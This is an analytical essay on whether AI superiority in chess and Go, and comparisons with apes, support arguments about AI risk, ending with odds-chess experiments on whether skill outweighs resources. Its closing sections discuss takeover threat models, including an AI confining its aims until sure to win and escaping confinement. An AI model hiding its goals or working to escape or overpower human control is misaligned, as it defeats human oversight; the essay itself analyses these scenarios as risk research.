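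### Apes and children on the same tests

Researchers can measure some gaps between species directly. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as cups changed places, choosing the larger of two quantities and using a stick to reach food. The social tasks included copying a solution, understanding a pointing gesture and working out what someone was trying to do.

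| Group | Number tested | Physical tasks correct | Social tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 105 | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 106 | 68% | 33–36% |
| Orangutans | 32 | 59% | 33–36% |

The children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks. Chimpanzees did better at tracking cups that changed places, adding quantities and using a stick, while children did better at following a reward that was moved out of sight and at judging causes before they acted.

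The tie partly results from the study's design. According to *Higher social skills distinctly human* (2007), a news report on the study, the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were 3 to 21 years old, so many were adults. Human adults would presumably have solved nearly every task. The study shows which skills appear early in humans, but it doesn't measure how far an adult human is ahead of an adult chimpanzee.

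The gap between chimpanzees and toddlers on the social tasks can be converted into rating points by treating each trial as a game against the task. The difference between the chimpanzees' 35% and the toddlers' 74% is then about 290 points, much less than Stockfish's lead over Carlsen. This does not show that Carlsen is further below Stockfish than a chimpanzee is below a toddler, because the 290 points depend on how hard the tasks are and how often guessing works.

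The same tests also find little difference between some species that one would expect to differ. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) tested 13 macaques and 5 baboons, whose ancestors split from those of the apes more than 20 million years ago. The monkeys' results were largely comparable to the apes'. Chimpanzees beat the macaques only in spatial understanding and tool use, and in none of the social tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for a bird species.

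Schmitt and colleagues warn that the tests were designed around specifically human skills, so they may underestimate both the animals' abilities and the differences between species. Monkeys, ravens and apes may really be as similar as their scores suggest, but a test on which most animals do poorly can't rank them well. An olympiad paper has the same problem when all the AI systems taking it get full marks.

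### Chimpanzees' memory for numerals

Chimpanzees may be ahead of humans at remembering where numerals appeared on a screen. In 2007 the primatologists Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa showed chimpanzees numerals scattered over a touch screen. White squares then covered the numerals, and the chimpanzee had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Guessing succeeds once in 120 tries with five numerals and once in 362,880 with nine. The best performer, a young chimpanzee called Ayumu, did better than university students when the numerals were visible for only a fraction of a second.

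The comparison was unfair because the chimpanzee Ayumu had practised extensively and the students had not. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) found that two people who practised became as accurate as Ayumu. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins) quotes a 2010 letter to *Science* in which Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson complained that the claim of chimpanzee superiority had spread widely despite this "basic methodological error".

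Matsuzawa did not consider the matter settled. According to New Hampshire Public Radio (2014), he could not believe that scientists would train themselves to beat a chimpanzee at the one thing chimpanzees do better. He later reported that people in his own tests improved with practice, but none had matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals. The people who caught up with Ayumu had worked with five numerals, so both reports could be right.

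On either view, practice changed the size of the gap a great deal. Practice also complicates comparisons between AI and people, because engines play far more practice games than a person could in a lifetime. Part of an engine's lead over a champion may therefore come from experience. The lead is still just as real, since a person could not get as much practice.

### Chimpanzees in competitive games

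Chimpanzees can also play very simple games against each other. In a study published in 2014 by Matsuzawa, the economist Colin Camerer and others, pairs of chimpanzees each chose left or right on a touch screen. One player won food if the choices matched, and the other won if they differed. An opponent can exploit any predictable habit, so the best policy is to choose unpredictably, in proportions that depend on the rewards. If a match on the left earns the player who wins on matches three times as much as a match on the right, the other player should choose left only a quarter of the time. The chimpanzees' choices were closer to these ideal proportions than those of the human groups in the study.

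The chimpanzees may have reached the right proportions by trial and error, so their play doesn't show that they reason better than people about opponents. The game also leaves little room for skill. When the rewards are equal, a player who chooses left or right by coin toss wins half the rounds on average against any opponent, so even a superintelligence could not gain an average lead over a chimpanzee that played this way.

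### When one side cannot play at all

Chess ratings can't measure the difference between a mouse and a chimpanzee. "Mice can't play chess", as Alexander puts it, and neither can chimpanzees. If a trainer taught a chimpanzee to touch legal moves on a screen, and it chose among them at random, it would get a very low rating. A mouse choosing at random would get the same rating, and so would a person who picked moves by rolling dice.

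Carlsen's lead over a chimpanzee can't be measured in rating points, so it can't be compared with Stockfish's lead over Carlsen. A rating gap requires two players who can play to win. Carlsen and Stockfish meet that condition, as do a beginner and Carlsen.

Protein structure prediction is where humans come closest to a chimpanzee's inability to play chess. But people know what a protein structure is, wrote the program that predicts it, and can use that program. No tool lets a chimpanzee play chess in this sense, because the chimpanzee doesn't know what it would be trying to do. The Riemann proof is a harder case, because people understand the theorem but not yet the proof.

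### The argument from games to AI risk

Writers seldom spell out how an engine's lead in chess or Go is supposed to support a conclusion about AI risk. A full version of the argument needs four premises:

1. AI leads the best humans by a measured amount.
2. That amount resembles the gap between humans and other species.
3. A lead in closed games predicts a lead in open-ended matters such as science, business, politics and war.
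4. Skill outweighs large disadvantages in resources.

If all four premises hold, an AI that starts with few resources could come to control humanity's future, much as humans came to control the future of gorillas. Each premise can fail without the others failing, and some arguments for AI risk don't need all four.

### Is there a measured lead?

The first premise has the best support. The ratings, the match with handicap stones and other results all support it. For example, *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* mentions that the engine Komodo beat Nakamura in November 2020 after starting two pawns down. The size of the lead is uncertain, because the rating gap in chess could be 850 points or little more than half that, and KataGo's lead disappeared against people who had learned its weakness. But nobody seriously disputes that AI is ahead in ordinary play.

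### Does the lead resemble a gap between species?

The best argument that AI's lead over humans is as large as the gaps between species is that game results show only a small part of the difference. In chess, draws limit the lead that even a perfect player could have over Carlsen. Someone who knew humans and chimpanzees only from the left-or-right game would think them about equal. Similarly, a modest lead in chess or Go is compatible with an enormous difference in general ability.

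The real world may have no such limit, or a much higher one. In chess, both players choose from the same legal moves. Humans overpowered other animals by making spears, traps and guns, which the animals could not have anticipated, rather than by getting better at biting or climbing. An AI that could invent new technology might gain a comparable advantage over people, which could not be predicted from board games.

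However, this argument only explains why games might not show a species-like gap, and gives no evidence that such a gap exists. The observable gap between AI and people differs from the one between people and chimpanzees. Shin Jinseo beat KataGo twice when given two handicap stones, and grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas from a few examples, whereas no amount of teaching would enable a chimpanzee to play chess or Go.

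A different objection is that the comparison assumes all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* criticises this "linear model". On the alternative view, an AI can be far ahead of people at one task and behind them at another that looks easier. Animals are also hard to rank this way. Herrmann and colleagues mention the exceptional memory of birds that hide food and the navigation of homing pigeons, and the chimpanzees in their study outdid the children at several tasks.

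If there is no line, "as far above us as we are above chimpanzees" has no exact meaning. That should not reassure us much, because the same paper argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures don't rule out outstanding general intelligence. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones and its strength elsewhere on the board are therefore both poor evidence of how strong AI is in general.

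Someone worried about AI could also drop the second premise, because one side can clearly win a contest without a species-like gap. The essay on Stockfish argues this using the engine's trouble with fortresses. Its author expects that an AI that dominated people at everything except one set of puzzles would still be quite capable of taking over the world.

Small advantages also add up over many encounters. If one side has a 60% chance of winning each of 101 independent encounters, which corresponds to a rating lead of only 70 points, it will win the majority about 98% of the time. Real conflicts differ from this model because one early defeat can decide everything and the losing side can change its methods. But human societies have conquered one another many times without any difference in species, so a lead much smaller than our lead over gorillas could be enough.

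### Do leads in closed games predict leads elsewhere?

Closed games have fixed rules and a clear winner, and chess and Go also have no hidden information. An engine can play millions of practice games, and the result of each is available as soon as it ends. Nobody can practise running a country or fighting a war in that way, so skill at games might not carry over to these tasks.

Chess engines' skill is confined to chess. Stockfish can't play Go or plan a business. Some evidence suggests the same is true of people. *Chess players' performance beyond 64 squares* reports an experiment with more than 6,000 chess players, from amateurs to world-class grandmasters, playing a game called a beauty contest. In the usual version, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best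 choice is 33. If everyone else works that out, the best choice is 22, and so on down to 0.

The grandmasters behaved very much like other people, even when they played only against opponents of about their own strength. The study concludes that their skills are rather specific to chess. But doing well in the guessing game also depends on predicting how far others will reason, since a player who reasons all the way to 0 will lose if the others stop at 33. Grandmasters might therefore be capable of deeper reasoning and sensibly choose not to use it. A limit on how well skills transfer in human brains also wouldn't necessarily apply to machines.

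The argument for the premise has become stronger since 2017, because AI has gained a lead outside games. That year, a commenter on Alexander's essay wrote that the main worry was deep learning going easily from "understanding Go" to "understanding physics" and then to everything else. Go programs never did this, but companies built general-purpose models that learn from text, and by 2026 these were solving famous open problems in mathematics.

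Mathematics is still like games in that a computer can check whether a proof is right. In politics and business, feedback is slow and ambiguous, and a plan can fail for reasons unrelated to its quality. The progress in mathematics is good evidence that AI's abilities extend beyond board games, but weaker evidence about fields in which nobody can quickly tell a good answer from a bad one.

There may also be limits that intelligence can't overcome. Benthall (2017), in *Don’t Fear the Reaper*, argues that the scenario in Bostrom's book depends on a system rapidly getting better at predicting its surroundings by modifying itself. Using a mathematical model of a reasoning agent, Benthall finds important limits on this and rejects the scenario. Statistics offers a simple example of such a limit. A random poll of n people estimates an evenly split vote with a typical error of:

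error = 0.5 / √n

A poll of 1,000 people has an error of about 1.6 percentage points, and halving that error takes 4,000 people. A cleverer analyst can't halve it with only the same 1,000 answers.

However, the limit applies to one source of information, and an analyst could look for others, such as past elections or what people write online. An AI that was better at finding and combining evidence would still have an advantage. It would also only need to predict events better than its rivals.

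In 2015, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio raised a related doubt, which Brundage quotes. AI research might run into a "wall" because problems become exponentially more complex, and human intelligence may face the same wall. Computers might then become as smart as people, with faster access to knowledge, but not vastly smarter. Bengio suggested that this could also explain why whales and elephants, which have larger brains than humans, aren't superintelligent. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 make a wall at the human level look unlikely in that field, though there could still be one at a higher level.

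Humans may owe their lead over other species to learning from one another rather than to individual intelligence. Herrmann and colleagues tested this by comparing children with other apes. Greater general intelligence should have put the children ahead on all kinds of task, but they were ahead mainly on the social ones, as expected if humans are specialised for learning from one another. On this view, a child who grew up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills. Gorillas lost control of their future to societies that had accumulated tools and knowledge over thousands of generations, and one person alone in a forest does not have that power over them.

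Whether this makes AI less worrying is unclear. An isolated AI system, however clever, would arguably lack a society of its own. The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar point about innovation. He thinks intelligence is a name for skill at many mental tasks, supported by many good modules, so there is no single place to improve it and one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. But AI models learn from an enormous written record of human culture. Developers can also copy them, and a thousand copies could share what they learn far faster than a thousand people can. Bostrom counts copying among the great advantages of digital minds.

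### Can skill make up for fewer resources?

An AI that came into conflict with humanity would probably start with much less than humanity has, because people control the armies, the power stations and the buildings that house the computers. But Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has compared humanity's position to that of an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. The amateur should expect to lose, almost regardless of the details of the game.

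titotal tested this comparison by playing Stockfish 14 with a handicap. Titotal had an estimated FIDE rating of about 1100. Stockfish ran on Lichess at its highest level, with one second per move, and titotal put its rating at 3549. By the Elo formula, titotal would score about one point in 1.3 million games without a handicap.

| Stockfish starts without | Result | Titotal's estimated win rate |
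|---|---|---|
| A queen | 1 loss in 10 games | About 90% |
| Two bishops | 2 wins and 2 losses | About 50% |
| A rook | First draw after about 20 games, first win after about 30 more | About 2% |
| A knight | Lost every game | 0% |

Titotal's method was to avoid serious mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. At queen odds, the human starts with 39 points of material and Stockfish with 30, counting a queen as 9, so the human has 30% more. After all the bishops and knights have been exchanged, the totals are 27 and 18, and the human has 50% more. Stockfish also has fewer pieces left to set traps with.

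The rook was much less useful than the two bishops, even though the usual values differ by only one point, because a resource helps only if it can be used when it is needed. A rook begins the game shut in the corner and is most valuable near the end, so titotal was in effect playing the opening against Stockfish with equal forces. The extra material had often gone by the time the rook could help.

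Titotal concluded that there is always some imbalance in resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. People might therefore win against a much more intelligent AI if they discovered it early, or if they had help from a weaker AI they could control. But titotal did not claim to know what real-world advantage would be equivalent to a queen in chess. It would have to be far more than 30% extra people, since generals have often beaten much larger armies.

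The experiment was flawed because Stockfish is an ordinary engine and plays badly when giving odds. When titotal was a child, titotal's father, a strong club player far below Stockfish's level, often won their games after giving up a queen. The essay also quotes Kaufman's estimate that a knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master but perhaps only 50 to a typical eight-year-old. By that reasoning, a queen should not have been enough for a player rated 1100 to beat a 3549-rated engine that played well when giving odds.

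Results from the Leela odds bots confirmed this. By December 2025, according to Lc0, only a player close to international master strength could break even with Leela in blitz at queen odds. Someone rated 1100 is about 1,300 points below that level, and the Elo formula predicts that they would score less than one point in 1,000 games. The true figure is probably higher, because weak players can sometimes get a draw by repetition and the formula is unreliable for such large rating gaps, but it is still far below titotal's 90%.

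The time limit explains part of the difference, but there are no good results for queen odds in long games. If Kaufman's estimates for smaller handicaps continue in a straight line, the break-even rating would be about 1600, and a player rated 1100 would score about 5%. This rough extrapolation suggests that titotal would have lost most games against Leela even with plenty of time.

The odds bots therefore overturned the finding that a queen is enough for an amateur, but not the more general claim that enough material beats any amount of skill. A commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess, beat Leela when it was missing both bishops and both knights. The win came after about nine attempts, one of which ended in stalemate. Once Leela had only a few pieces left, it had so few possible moves that the commenter could check each one for danger.

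That essay collects results from many handicaps, and its author thinks the data exaggerate Leela's strength. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing find the games interesting and continue. Many also copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse. The author guesses that these effects together inflate Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points, which is not nearly enough to make the original result hold.

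The author recommends playing Leela to anyone who believes that structural advantages usually beat intelligence. The author thinks odds chess does little to settle the narrower question of whether people could confine a powerful AI and make it do useful research. People on both sides of that debate already mostly agree about when escape is plausible. The author worries instead that people can't easily tell good research from research that only looks good, and that developers will keep making their systems more capable even when those systems seem increasingly able to escape.

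Chess differs from a real conflict in ways that could help either side. Titotal points out that the real world has secrets, new technology and betrayal, all of which favour the more intelligent side. But an AI might depend on people for its electricity and hardware, and its disadvantage could be much greater than the loss of a queen. Greater intelligence would also do little to stop a missile already heading for the building that houses its computers.

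Some readers of the essay questioned whether the AI would have to fight at such a disadvantage. In chess, both players know that the game has begun and can see every piece. One reader replied that finding a hostile AI early is a contest of intelligence, and that a superintelligence would hide its aims until it was sure to win. Another suggested that an AI's knowledge should count as a resource, since it has read almost everything. Unlike in chess, the starting position is not fixed, because people decide how much money, computing power and access to give an AI before any conflict begins.
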